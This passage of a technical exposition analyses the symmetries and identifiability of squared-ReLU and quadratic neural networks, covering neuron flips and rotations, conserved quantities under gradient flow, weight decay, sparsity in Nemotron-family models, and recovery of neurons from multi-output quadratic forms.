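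since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=z^2$. Flipping one neuron in this way changes the network's output by a quadratic form. Flipping a set $F$ of neurons leaves the output the same exactly when the forms cancel:

$$\sum_{i\in F}a_i\,w_iw_i^\top=0 .$$

For each non-empty set $F$, this equation holds only on a measure-zero set of weights. A network has finitely many choices of $F$, so generic weights allow no flips. A one-output network of squared-ReLU neurons with at least two inputs is globally identifiable, however many neurons it has.

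Special weights do allow flips. The forms $ww^\top$ of three vectors on three different lines are always linearly independent, so at least four neurons must flip together. Here is a case with four:

$$f(x)=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-\tfrac12\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12\sigma(x_1-x_2).$$

Flipping the signs of all four read-in vectors and all four readouts leaves the function unchanged, because $x_1^2+x_2^2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. At the input $(1,2)$, the original network gives $1+4-4.5-0=0.5$, and the flipped network, where only the last neuron is active, also gives $\tfrac12(2-1)^2=0.5$. Unless there are spare neurons, no continuous path of solutions joins the two networks, so even this exception is a separate solution rather than a rotation.

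For ReLU, the corresponding flip reverses the read-in vector but keeps the readout. The original and flipped neurons' outputs differ by the linear function $a\,w^\top x$, so the flips of the neurons in $F$ cancel when $\sum_{i\in F}a_iw_i=0$. Portilheiro and colleagues do not determine these orientations in their argument and note only that there are finitely many choices.

Adding biases changes little. The plane becomes $w^\top x+b=0$, and its position determines the ratio of $b$ to the length of $w$. A flip changes the output by $a(w^\top x+b)^2$, so the quadratic, linear and constant parts all have to cancel, although an output bias can absorb the constant.

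### Pairs that can rotate

Two neurons on the same plane are the exception that brings rotation back. If they have read-in vectors $w$ and $-w$ and the same readout $a$, together they compute

$$a\,\sigma(w^\top x)+a\,\sigma(-w^\top x)=a\,(w^\top x)^2 .$$

Two squared-ReLU neurons with opposite read-in vectors and equal readouts act as one squared neuron, because the jumps in their second derivatives cancel at the plane they share. Two such pairs can therefore be rotated into each other. With readouts of 1, the four read-in vectors $\pm(\sqrt3,0)$ and $\pm(0,1)$ compute $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, and so do $\pm(1.22,-0.71)$ and $\pm(1.22,0.71)$, up to rounding. With $m$ pairs of positive readout, the group $O(m)$ acts on the pairs, moving both members of each pair together. Pairs whose readouts have opposite signs are mixed by boosts instead. Any unpaired neurons stay fixed, because the function's second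 derivative still jumps at their planes.

The jump argument also bounds the number of squared-ReLU neurons needed to represent a pure quadratic form. Every jump has to vanish, so each plane needs neurons active on both sides. A form of rank $r$ therefore takes at least $2r$ neurons, twice as many as with the plain square, and a network of exactly that size consists of pairs of neurons active on opposite sides of the same plane.

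The function determines the directions of near-pairs, but only weakly. If the two neurons in a near-pair have strengths 1 and 0.9, together they compute 0.9 times a pure square plus 0.1 times a one-sided neuron along the same unit vector. The Hessian still jumps at the plane, by a tenth of what the stronger neuron alone would give. Rotating two near-pairs into each other changes the function only through these small one-sided remainders, so a network could drift far along this rotation with little increase in loss.

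Generic weights contain no pairs, but training can preserve pairs that are present at initialization. If the target satisfies $f(-x)=f(x)$, the input distribution is symmetric under $x \mapsto -x$, and the network's neurons start in exact pairs, then the gradients within each pair mirror each other and the pairs persist.

Limited data can restore rotations, as pairing does. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, work out when a ReLU network with one hidden layer is identifiable from its values on a bounded set of inputs. A neuron's kink can be detected only from inputs on both sides of it. A squared-ReLU neuron that is active on every input in such a set computes a plain square there, and two such neurons with equal readouts can rotate into each other, at least by small angles, without changing any output on the set.

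### What training does with the scale

Generic weights leave each neuron only its scale to vary, and gradient descent treats this freedom in a predictable way. Let $L$ be the training loss, and let $g_w$ and $g_a$ be its gradients with respect to $w$ and $a$. Rescaling doesn't change the function, so $L(cw,a/c^2)$ is the same for every positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

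$$w^\top g_w=2a\,g_a .$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $w$ changes at rate $-g_w$ and $a$ at rate $-g_a$. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(|w|^2-2a^2\right)=-2w^\top g_w+4a\,g_a=0 .$$

Each neuron's $|w|^2-2a^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. The coefficient 2 comes from the exponent in $a/c^2$. With several outputs, $a^2$ becomes the squared length of the readout column. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved the degree-one version, in which linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU neurons conserve $|w|^2-a^2$. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives such laws from continuous symmetries in general and compares them to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities in physics.

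The conserved quantity limits which weights a neuron can reach. If the quantity is negative, $a^2$ is always at least half its absolute value, so the readout can't reach zero or change sign. If the quantity is positive, the read-in vector can't vanish.

In real training, the quantity is not exactly conserved, because a gradient step of finite size $\eta$ changes it by $\eta^2(|g_w|^2-2g_a^2)$. This change is small for each step but can add up. Kunin and colleagues show that finite learning rates and weight decay both break such conservation laws, and they tested their corrected equations on a large image-recognition network.

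Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step, which amounts to adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(|w|^2+a^2)$ to the loss. If both layers have the same decay rate $\lambda$, the calculation above becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(|w|^2-2a^2\right)=-2\lambda\left(|w|^2-2a^2\right).$$

The imbalance dies away exponentially, and the neuron approaches $|w|^2=2a^2$. For ReLU the balanced state is $|w|^2=a^2$.

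Balance is also the cheapest way to write a neuron of given strength. With $s=a|w|^2$ fixed and $u=|w|^2$, the sum of squares is $u+s^2/u^2$. Its derivative vanishes at $u^3=2s^2$, where $a^2=u/2$, and the least cost is

$$|w|^2+a^2=\tfrac32u=3\cdot2^{-2/3}\,|s|^{2/3}\approx1.89\,|s|^{2/3}.$$

Portilheiro and colleagues give the formula for activations of any degree $q$, where the penalty grows as the strength raised to the power $2/(q+1)$. For $q=2$, their penalty is half as large as the one here because they use half the sum of squares.

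Take a neuron with $w=(3,4)$ and $a=0.5$. Its strength is $12.5$, and its squares sum to $25+0.25=25.25$.

| | Read-in vector | Readout | $\lvert w\rvert^2-2a^2$ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $(3,\,4)$ | $0.5$ | $24.5$ | $25.25$ |
| Balanced | $(1.56,\,2.08)$ | $1.84$ | $0$ | $10.18$ |

Both rows describe the same function. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the imbalance would stay at 24.5 even if the neuron's direction and strength changed.

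Because the exponent $2/3$ is less than one, the minimum sum of squares is smaller for a few strong neurons than for many weak ones with the same total strength. Splitting the balanced neuron into two with the same direction and half the strength each raises the sum from 10.18 to 12.83. For ReLU, the minimum is $2|a||w|$, which is proportional to the neuron's contribution, so splitting doesn't change it. The exponent matters more for plain squared neurons, because rotation can redistribute their strengths.

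### Noisy training

Portilheiro and colleagues ask which functions a network favors when noise keeps moving its weights. They model training as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus white noise whose size depends on a temperature $T$. They also add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights. A neuron's scale has no upper limit, so without the penalty, noise would carry the weights ever further along the fiber and they would never settle into a stable distribution.

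The answer depends on whether the temperature or the penalty goes to zero first. If the temperature does, the network ends up at the solution with the smallest penalty among those with the lowest loss, and the power $2/3$ determines which of the functions that fit equally well it selects. If the penalty goes to zero while the temperature stays positive, functions with larger fibers get more of the probability.

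For one hidden layer of degree $q$ and $n$ inputs, they calculate how this room depends on a neuron's strength. With squared ReLU, $q=2$:

| Number of inputs | Preference due to the scale freedom |
|---|---|
| more than 2 | none |
| 2 | none in the limit |
| 1 | towards weak neurons, in proportion to $\lvert s\rvert^{-1/2}$ |

So in any network of realistic size, the rescaling freedom by itself favors no strength and no direction.

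Weak neurons have a higher probability density when we measure probability per volume of function space instead of per unit of strength and direction. Turning a weak neuron hardly changes the function, so its possible directions occupy only a small region of function space. For ReLU, Portilheiro and colleagues find a density proportional to $|s|^{-(n-1)}$ for each neuron, apart from a factor that depends on the directions. They compare this to choosing a radius and an angle uniformly at random, which concentrates points near the center of a disk. The power is the same for squared ReLU because the effect of a small turn is also proportional to the strength.

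Deeper networks can end up in a more extreme state, which the paper calls neural heat death. If a set of weights with positive volume computes the zero function, and the loss grows without bound whenever a non-zero function is scaled up, then the probability of the zero function tends to one as the penalty vanishes. A squared-ReLU network with two or more hidden layers and no biases has such a set, because negative weights in a later layer switch off every neuron there. In simulations of a ReLU network with three hidden layers and no penalty, the output went to zero over time even though the loss rose. These results concern very long training with uniform noise. Minibatch noise has a different structure, as Portilheiro and colleagues acknowledge, so the results are a poor guide to a particular training run.

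### Squared ReLU in current language models

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, contains feed-forward layers, each of which is a network with one hidden layer applied to every token (a word or piece of a word). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU and no biases for these layers. The model has 31.6 billion parameters and splits each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales this architecture up to 120.6 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses Super's architecture with 550 billion. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the whole Nemotron family among the models that use squared ReLU.

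The evidence that squared ReLU improves models is modest. The usual alternative is SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of the input, one of them passed through a smooth nonlinearity. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, replaced SwiGLU with squared ReLU in a model of 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the parameter count, data and training recipe the same. Average accuracy on twelve benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 48.8%, which is 2.4 times the standard deviation between baseline runs. The gain is statistically significant after a lenient correction for the 19 changes they tested, but not after a strict (Bonferroni) one. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, found that squared-ReLU experts lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 2% compared with SwiGLU in models of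 75 and 152 million parameters.

A clearer difference is the number of exact zeros. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) uses these zeros to skip computations during training, and Zhu and colleagues use them to save memory. Both groups measured how common the zeros are. Ge also measured this, in a model whose experts combine a SwiGLU branch with a squared-ReLU branch.

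| Model | Exact zeros after squared ReLU |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | 92.7% on average; from 86.5% to 97.2% in the layers listed |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million | about 50% before training, 82% after |
| Llama-style models, 1 and 7 billion | more than 90% |
| Ge's mixed model, 1.03 billion | 85.75% in the squared-ReLU branch |

The figure starts at 50% because a random plane leaves about half of the inputs on each side. Training then moves the planes so that most tokens fall on the inactive side, even though nobody trained these models to be sparse.

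These figures limit how many neurons could belong to rotating pairs. For any input off the plane, exactly one member of a pair is active, so half of a pair's activations are non-zero. In Nemotron-H only 7.3% of all activations are non-zero, so at most 14.5% of the neurons can belong to pairs. The limit is 27% in the densest layer listed. Similarly, at most 7.3% of the neurons can be active on every token and so act as plain squares on the data. Most neurons in such a model, if they are active at all, therefore have a kink that some of the data can reveal.

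There is less evidence on whether trained models are balanced. In some expert layers of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA saw certain read-in vectors shrink towards zero during training, along with the readout columns of the same neurons. Balance predicts that the two shrink together, but NVIDIA's report doesn't compare their lengths with the ratio $|w|^2=2|p|^2$. The prediction also assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimizer that both Ge and Zhao, Lu and colleagues used, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the relation $w^\top g_w=2a\,g_a$ no longer implies a conserved quantity.

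The nGPT recipe removes the continuous rescaling by fixing all read-in vectors and readout columns at length 1 and setting each neuron's scale with a separate trainable number. Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested it on the Nemotron 3 architecture with up to 30 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 Super instead adds a symmetry. A linear map first compresses each token from 4,096 to 1,024 numbers, and most experts read only the compressed version. If this map is followed by any invertible $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrix and the change is undone in the read-in vectors of all these experts, the function stays the same. The read-in vectors themselves change, usually in direction as well as length. The kinks expose the combined reading, which is the expert's read-in vector traced back through the compression to the original 4,096 numbers.

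## Training a quadratic network as low-rank matrix factorization

When the activation is a plain square and the network has one output, the function depends on the weights only through $S=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(a)\,W$, so training amounts to searching for a matrix $S$. We can then use results about matrices to find how much the data can determine, and what else determines which weights training reaches.

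### One equation per example

A training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ asks for

$$x_i^\top S\,x_i=y_i .$$

This equation is linear in the entries of $S$. For the input $(1,2)$, it is $S_{11}+4S_{12}+4S_{22}=y$. A network of width $r$ can represent only matrices of rank at most $r$, so fitting it means solving linear equations for a low-rank matrix in factored form, a problem known as low-rank matrix factorization or matrix sensing. The data can determine at most $S$, not its individual factors.

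A symmetric $d\times d$ matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so that many generic examples determine it. Far fewer are enough if all readouts are 1 and the target has low rank, as Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis (2021), in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets*, show. Suppose a teacher of rank $r$ labels inputs with random directions. Once the number of examples exceeds a constant times $dr$, then with high probability every network with readouts 1 that fits them exactly has the teacher's $S$. This holds for any training algorithm, and even if the network is much wider than the teacher. The weights $W$ are then known up to a rotation. (The paper credits Kabanava and colleagues with a stronger version from 2016.)

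The result depends on $S$ having no negative eigenvalues. Roddenberry and colleagues demonstrate this with a $16\times16$ image, treated as the read-in vector of a single neuron with 256 inputs. They took 2,560 measurements, while a symmetric $256\times256$ matrix has 32,896 free entries. Solving the measurement equations alone gave a noisy image. Also requiring that $S$ have no negative eigenvalues recovered the image almost perfectly. A wide network with readouts of both signs can represent any symmetric matrix, so it does not impose this constraint.

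### The training equation for S

Let $\ell(S)$ be the loss as a function of $S$ and $G$ its gradient, a symmetric matrix. With all readouts fixed at 1, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $W$ as $2WG$. Under gradient flow, $\dot W=-2WG$, and therefore

$$\dot S=\dot W^\top W+W^\top\dot W=-2\,(GS+SG).$$

Since $G$ depends only on $S$, so does the whole right-hand side. Cheng derives this equation and its counterpart for gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

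$$S_{k+1}=(I-2\eta G_k)\,S_k\,(I-2\eta G_k).$$

Two networks that start as rotations of each other therefore compute the same function at every step of training, even though their weights differ. To check this, Cheng trained five rotated copies of a network with 20 inputs and 5 neurons on the same 80 examples. Their matrices $S$ never differed by more than about 3 parts in $10^{15}$, which is rounding error.

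The factor $S$ on the right also makes the rate of change depend on the current $S$. If $S$ and $G$ share an eigenvector, with eigenvalues $\lambda$ and $g$, then $\dot\lambda=-4g\lambda$, so $\lambda$ grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size, and an eigenvalue of zero stays zero. More generally, gradient flow preserves the rank of $S$ for all finite times, and a finite step can lower the rank but never raise it.

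Weak directions are also the last to converge. At a perfect fit, the Hessian of the loss with respect to $W$ has $r(r-1)/2$ zero eigenvalues caused by rotation, which don't affect how fast the function converges. Cheng removes these directions and predicts the slowest rate of convergence from the smallest remaining eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is also zero, the data leave some direction of $S$ undetermined, at least locally. In tests with 8 inputs, 2 neurons and 800 examples, the measured rate fell from 3.01 to 0.83 as the target's smaller eigenvalue decreased from 1 to 0.25, and it agreed with the prediction to within 0.024%. These runs started very close to the solution, so they provide little evidence about early training.

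Cheng also tested recovery from data, with 10 inputs and a target of rank 2, which has 19 free dimensions. Training started from an estimate computed from the examples,

$$\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_ix_i^\top-I),$$

whose average over Gaussian inputs is exactly the target. Cheng kept its two largest positive eigenvalues and ran gradient descent from there, 16 times for each sample size. With 38 examples, 2 of the 16 runs recovered the target. With 76 examples 15 did, and with 152 all of them did. The paper's own guarantee would require about $2\times10^{16}$ examples, so it is no guide to how much data one needs in practice.

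When the data leave $S$ undetermined, the fit that gradient flow reaches depends on where it starts. Cheng studies networks with $d$ neurons that start at $S=\varepsilon^2I$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the trace of the final $S$ approaches the minimum among all fits without negative eigenvalues. In an example with two equations for a $7\times7$ matrix, this minimum is 1.3, and the flow with $\varepsilon=0.005$ ends at a trace 0.0011 higher. Many matrices in this example share the minimum trace. Two of their eigenvalues must add up to 0.7, and as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the flow brings both to 0.35.

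The proof assumes that the measurement matrices commute. For matrices of the form $x_ix_i^\top$, this happens only if every pair of inputs is parallel or perpendicular, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary datasets. The theorem also addresses only the choice between functions, not the choice between rotated weights that compute the same function.

Once the readouts train as well, $S$ no longer follows a closed equation. Its rate of change gains the term $-\sum_i(w_i^\top Gw_i)\,w_iw_i^\top$, which depends on the individual neurons. The two earlier networks for $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, one with read-in vectors along the axes and one rotated by 45 degrees, both have readouts 1. If $G$ has ones off the diagonal and zeros on it, $S_{12}$ changes at rate $-8$ in the first network and $-11$ in the second. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore learn from the same data at different speeds.

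### Where training gets stuck

Arjevani and colleagues train both layers and study the minima of the loss. If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, and the loss is a smooth convex function of $S$, the loss has no "spurious valleys", meaning that any weights can be changed continuously, without ever raising the loss, until the loss is as low as the network can achieve.

Gradient descent may still fail to find such a path. Suppose the target is positive at every non-zero input, all read-in vectors are zero and all readouts are negative. Any small change to the weights leaves the output zero or negative, which can't improve the fit, so this is a local minimum at any width. Moving a readout through zero to a positive value escapes it without raising the loss, but the gradient in that direction is zero. Plain squares also have the same conserved quantity as squared ReLU, $|w|^2-2a^2$.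 If it is negative for every neuron, a network that starts with only positive readouts keeps them positive and can never fit a negative target. Arjevani and colleagues note that such starts become unlikely in wide networks if the signs are random.

A network with fewer neurons than inputs generally can't match its target $S_\star$ and has to approximate it. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error is

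$$2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2)+(\mathrm{tr}\,M)^2,\qquad M=S-S_\star .$$

When the target has full rank and distinct eigenvalues, all critical points of this loss have the same form. A critical $S$ of rank $k$ keeps $k$ of the target's eigenvectors and drops the rest. Each kept eigenvalue shifts by the sum of the dropped ones divided by $k+2$. The shift comes from the second term of the loss, which penalizes any difference between the student's trace and the target's.

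To test this, they used a teacher with five inputs and eigenvalues $-4,-2,1,3,5$, and trained a student of width 3 1,000 times by stochastic gradient descent on 50,000 Gaussian inputs. The theory gives 25 critical points other than $S=0$. Six of them are minima among matrices of their own rank, two for each of the ranks 1, 2 and 3. The trained students ended near four of these six minima.

We can work out why there should be four. A student of rank 1 or 2 has a spare neuron. If its read-in vector $w$ grows slightly from zero, the loss changes by about $a\,w^\top Gw$. The student is stuck only if this is never negative for the sign that $a$ happens to have. For two of the six candidates (the one that keeps $-4$ and $5$, and the one that keeps only $5$), $G$ has eigenvalues of both signs, so a spare neuron of either sign can lower the loss. That leaves one minimum for each possible number of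 positive readouts:

| Positive readouts | Teacher eigenvalues kept | Student eigenvalues | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,\,5$ | $1.75,\ 3.75$ | 54.5 |
| 2 | $-4,\,3,\,5$ | $-4.2,\ 2.8,\ 4.8$ | 10.4 |
| 1 | $-4,\,-2,\,5$ | $-3.2,\ -1.2,\ 5.8$ | 26.4 |
| 0 | $-4$ | $-1.67$ | 110.7 |

The global minimum is in the second row. A student in any other row can reach it only if a readout changes sign, and the rank of $S$ has to drop below 3 on the way if it isn't already lower. A student stuck in another row therefore has the wrong readout signs, which rotations and boosts can't correct.

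Arjevani and colleagues then repeated the experiment with each input coordinate uniform on $[-1,1]$. Counting students as distinct if their matrices $S$ differed by more than 0.05, they found 42, compared with 5 under Gaussian inputs. These students compute different functions, so they lie in different fibers. Arjevani and colleagues relate the increase to a theorem that, for rank-one students with $n$ inputs, the loss has $(3^n-1)/2$ critical points under some non-Gaussian input distributions and $n$ under Gaussian inputs. For five inputs, these counts are 121 and 5.

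The theorem's proof uses distributions with very heavy tails, though, and the uniform distribution has light tails. Uniform inputs also have a third of the variance, which makes the gradients roughly nine times smaller. The learning rate and number of epochs stayed the same, so some of the 42 students may not have finished training.

### Fixed readouts: the starting rotation survives

Suppose now that training has settled on a function. Which of its weight settings do we get?

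With all readouts fixed at 1, neither the loss nor weight decay influences the rotation. The weight decay penalty $|W|^2=\mathrm{tr}\,S$ is the same for every rotated copy, though it does favor functions with small trace. In the equation $\dot W=-2WG$, $G$ multiplies from the right, so all read-in vectors undergo the same linear map of the input space. Rotating the starting weights from $W_0$ to $RW_0$ changes the final weights from $W$ to $RW$.

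If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every rotation of the trained network is equally likely. For a two-neuron network that has learned $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, the first read-in vector lies within 5 degrees of an input axis in only about 13% of runs. Rotations are also equally likely under stochastic gradient descent, with or without weight decay, but not under AdamW, because it rescales each weight separately by an amount that depends on the rotation.

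Noise in the weights doesn't make any rotation more likely either. Under the Langevin dynamics that Portilheiro and colleagues study, the long-run distribution depends only on the loss and the penalty, so it is also uniform over rotations. Noise can still make some functions more likely than others. For linear networks, they find that it favors low-rank matrices. For quadratic networks, the effect depends on width. With $r\ge d$ neurons, the classical formula for the Wishart distribution gives an extra factor of $\det(S)^{(r-d-1)/2}$ in the density of $S$. This factor makes nearly singular matrices more likely when $r=d$, has no effect when $r=d+1$, and makes them less likely in wider networks.

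### Readouts of both signs: conserved overlaps

When some readouts are fixed at $+1$ and others at $-1$, the fiber also contains boosts, and training treats these differently. Let $W_+$ hold the read-in vectors of the $p$ positive neurons and $W_-$ those of the $q$ negative ones, so that $S=W_+^\top W_+-W_-^\top W_-$. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot W_+=-2W_+G,\qquad \dot W_-=+2W_-G,$$

and hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,W_+W_-^\top=-2W_+GW_-^\top+2W_+GW_-^\top=0 .$$

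The entries of $W_+W_-^\top$ are the overlaps (inner products) between positive and negative read-in vectors. Gradient flow conserves each overlap for any data, which gives one conserved quantity per boost direction. Rotations give no conserved quantity, because two neurons of the same sign satisfy only $w_i^\top\dot w_j=w_j^\top\dot w_i$, which restricts how the weights move but does not keep any function of the weights constant.

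For $x_1^2-x_2^2$, the network with read-in vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has overlap 0, while the boosted network with $(\tfrac54,\tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac54)$ has overlap $1.875$. Gradient flow can never turn one into the other, even along a path through networks that compute other functions.

Weight decay can. Adding $\tfrac\lambda2|W|^2$ to the loss adds $-\lambda W_+$ and $-\lambda W_-$ to the two equations, and then

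$$\frac{d}{dt}\,W_+W_-^\top=-2\lambda\,W_+W_-^\top .$$

The overlaps decay exponentially, halving every 35 units of time when $\lambda=0.01$. In the limit, where they are zero, the positive neurons span a space perpendicular to that of the negative ones. $W_+^\top W_+$ is then the part of $S$ with positive eigenvalues, and $W_-^\top W_-$ is the negative part with its sign reversed. The remaining freedom is $O(p)\times O(q)$, separate orthogonal transformations within each group.

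The smallest-norm factor, built from the eigenvectors of $S$, lies in this part of the fiber, and every network in this part has the same penalty $|W|^2$. This penalty is the sum of the traces of $W_+^\top W_+$ and $W_-^\top W_-$. By the triangle inequality for the nuclear norm, it is at least the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of $S$, with equality when the overlaps vanish. Portilheiro and colleagues obtain the same kind of effective penalty for linear networks, where the smallest squared norm over a fiber is proportional to the sum of the product matrix's singular values.

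### Trained readouts: weight decay selects eigenvectors

Training the readouts changes what weight decay can distinguish. With equal decay on both layers, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_i(|w_i|^2+a_i^2)$. For a neuron of strength $s$, the least possible value is about $1.89\,|s|^{2/3}$, as for squared ReLU. After each neuron has settled into its cheapest scale, the network costs

$$1.89\sum_i|s_i|^{2/3}.$$

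Rotation changes the strengths, so it now changes the penalty. The networks with the lowest penalty are those in which every neuron's read-in vector is an eigenvector of $S$.

To prove this for an $S$ with $r$ positive eigenvalues and no negative ones, take a network with $r$ neurons. All its readouts are positive, and we can set them to 1 for the moment, since rescaling doesn't affect strengths. Let $\lambda_j$ be the positive eigenvalues and $e_j$ the corresponding unit eigenvectors. The vectors $\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,e_j$ form one network in the fiber, and every other one is a rotation of it:

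$$w_i=\sum_jR_{ij}\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,e_j,\qquad s_i=|w_i|^2=\sum_jR_{ij}^2\,\lambda_j .$$

The squared entries of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1 along every row and every column. Each strength is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue contributes a total weight of 1 across the neurons. In the language of matrix theory, the eigenvalues majorize the strengths. Because $s^{2/3}$ is a concave function, its value at an average is at least the average of its values:

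$$s_i^{2/3}\ \ge\ \sum_jR_{ij}^2\,\lambda_j^{2/3}.$$

Summing over the neurons and using the column sums gives

$$\sum_is_i^{2/3}\ \ge\ \sum_j\lambda_j^{2/3}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the eigenvector network, up to the factor 1.89. Equality requires each neuron to average only over equal eigenvalues, which makes its read-in vector an eigenvector.

For $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, whose matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the costs are:

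| Rotation | Strengths | Sum of squares, readouts fixed at 1 | Least sum of squares, readouts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (eigenvectors) | 3 and 1 | 4 | 5.82 |
| 30° | 2.5 and 1.5 | 4 | 5.96 |
| 45° | 2 and 2 | 4 | 6.00 |

If the eigenvalues are all different, the weights with the lowest penalty are unique up to reordering the neurons and flipping the signs of read-in vectors. Repeated eigenvalues also allow some rotation. For example, every pair of perpendicular directions gives the same penalty for $x_1^2+x_2^2$.

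The result also holds with spare neurons and mixed signs. Let $S=P-N$, where $P$ contains the terms from the positive neurons and $N$ contains those from the negative neurons with their signs reversed. Since $N$ has no negative eigenvalues, the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of $P$ is at least that of $S$. The penalty on the positive neurons is therefore at least what the positive eigenvalues of $S$ require, and the same argument applies to the negative neurons and eigenvalues.

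At a global minimum of the loss plus this penalty, every active neuron is therefore an eigenvector of the learned $S$. Otherwise, moving along the fiber would lower the penalty without changing the loss. But an optimizer may not reach a global minimum. It can stop at one of the wrong solutions in the teacher–student table, for instance. Even when the network has learned the right function, the pull towards the eigenvectors may be weak. In the example, the penalty varies by only 3% along the fiber, and the force along the fiber is proportional to the decay rate, which is usually small. At 45 degrees the force is zero, because the penalty is at its maximum there.

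AdamW adds a further complication because it applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient, so it doesn't minimize the sum of loss and penalty. The experiments above don't test the prediction because Cheng's networks had fixed readouts, and Arjevani and colleagues compared their students by $S$ and its eigenvalues, which are the same for every network in a fiber.

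## Squared neurons with several outputs: when rotation disappears

If a network of squared neurons has $k$ outputs, each neuron has a readout column $p_i$ of $k$ numbers. Output $j$ is the quadratic form $x^\top S_jx$ with

$$S_j=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(a_j)\,W ,$$

where $a_j$ lists the neurons' readout weights for output $j$. All $k$ matrices share the same $W$, and a change of weights is a symmetry only if it preserves every one of them.

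A second output already rules out most rotations. Suppose that the read-in vectors are linearly independent and that every neuron has readout 1 for the first output. If we keep the readouts fixed, only orthogonal matrices $R$ preserve $S_1$. To preserve $S_2$ as well, $R$ has to satisfy $R^\top D_2R=D_2$ with $D_2=\mathrm{diag}(a_2)$. Multiplying by $R$ on the left gives $D_2R=RD_2$, and comparing the entries in row $i$ and column $l$ gives

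$$(a_{2i}-a_{2l})\,R_{il}=0 .$$

So $R$ can mix two neurons only if their second readouts are equal. If these readouts all differ, $R$ can only flip signs.

### Recovering the neurons from two matrices

A network could also change its readouts to compensate for new read-in vectors. To rule this out, suppose that there are two outputs and as many neurons as inputs, that $W$ is invertible, and that no neuron has a second readout of zero. Then

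$$S_1S_2^{-1}=W^\top D_1W\,W^{-1}D_2^{-1}(W^\top)^{-1}=W^\top\left(D_1D_2^{-1}\right)(W^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $W^\top$ are the read-in vectors, so this equation means that

$$S_1S_2^{-1}\,w_i=\frac{a_{1i}}{a_{2i}}\,w_i .$$

Each neuron's read-in vector is an eigenvector of $S_1S_2^{-1}$, and its eigenvalue is the ratio of the neuron's two readouts. If the ratios all differ, the only eigenvectors are multiples of the read-in vectors. Every network of this size that computes the same function has the same $S_1$ and $S_2$, so in that case it also has the same read-in vectors up to scale and order.

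This calculation is an example of simultaneous diagonalization, which means finding one invertible matrix $V$ that makes $V^\top S_jV$ diagonal for every $j$. Here $V=W^{-1}$ works. A single symmetric matrix has a continuous family of such $V$, but two matrices usually determine $V$ up to the order and scale of its columns.

Take two neurons with read-in vectors $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ and readout columns $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The two outputs have the matrices

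$$S_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output alone is $3x_1^2+6x_2^2$, which two neurons that read one input each could also compute. The second output contains the mixed term $2x_1x_2$, which those two neurons cannot produce. Now we forget the weights and work only from the matrices:

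$$S_1S_2^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is 3 and its determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. The corresponding eigenvectors are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are the original read-in vectors. To find the first readouts, we solve $S_1=\alpha\,w_1w_1^\top+\beta\,w_2w_2^\top$. The mixed entry gives $2\alpha-\beta=0$ and the top left entry gives $\alpha+\beta=3$, so $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$. The second readouts follow in the same way.

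The method fails if we change the second readout column from $(2,1)$ to $(2,2)$. Both neurons then have readout ratio 1, and both outputs equal $3x_1^2+6x_2^2$. The product $S_1S_2^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, so every vector is an eigenvector. A network with read-in vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and readout columns $(3,3)$ and $(6,6)$ computes the same function. After we rescale the neurons, a continuous rotation turns one network into the other.

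### The rule for parallel readout columns

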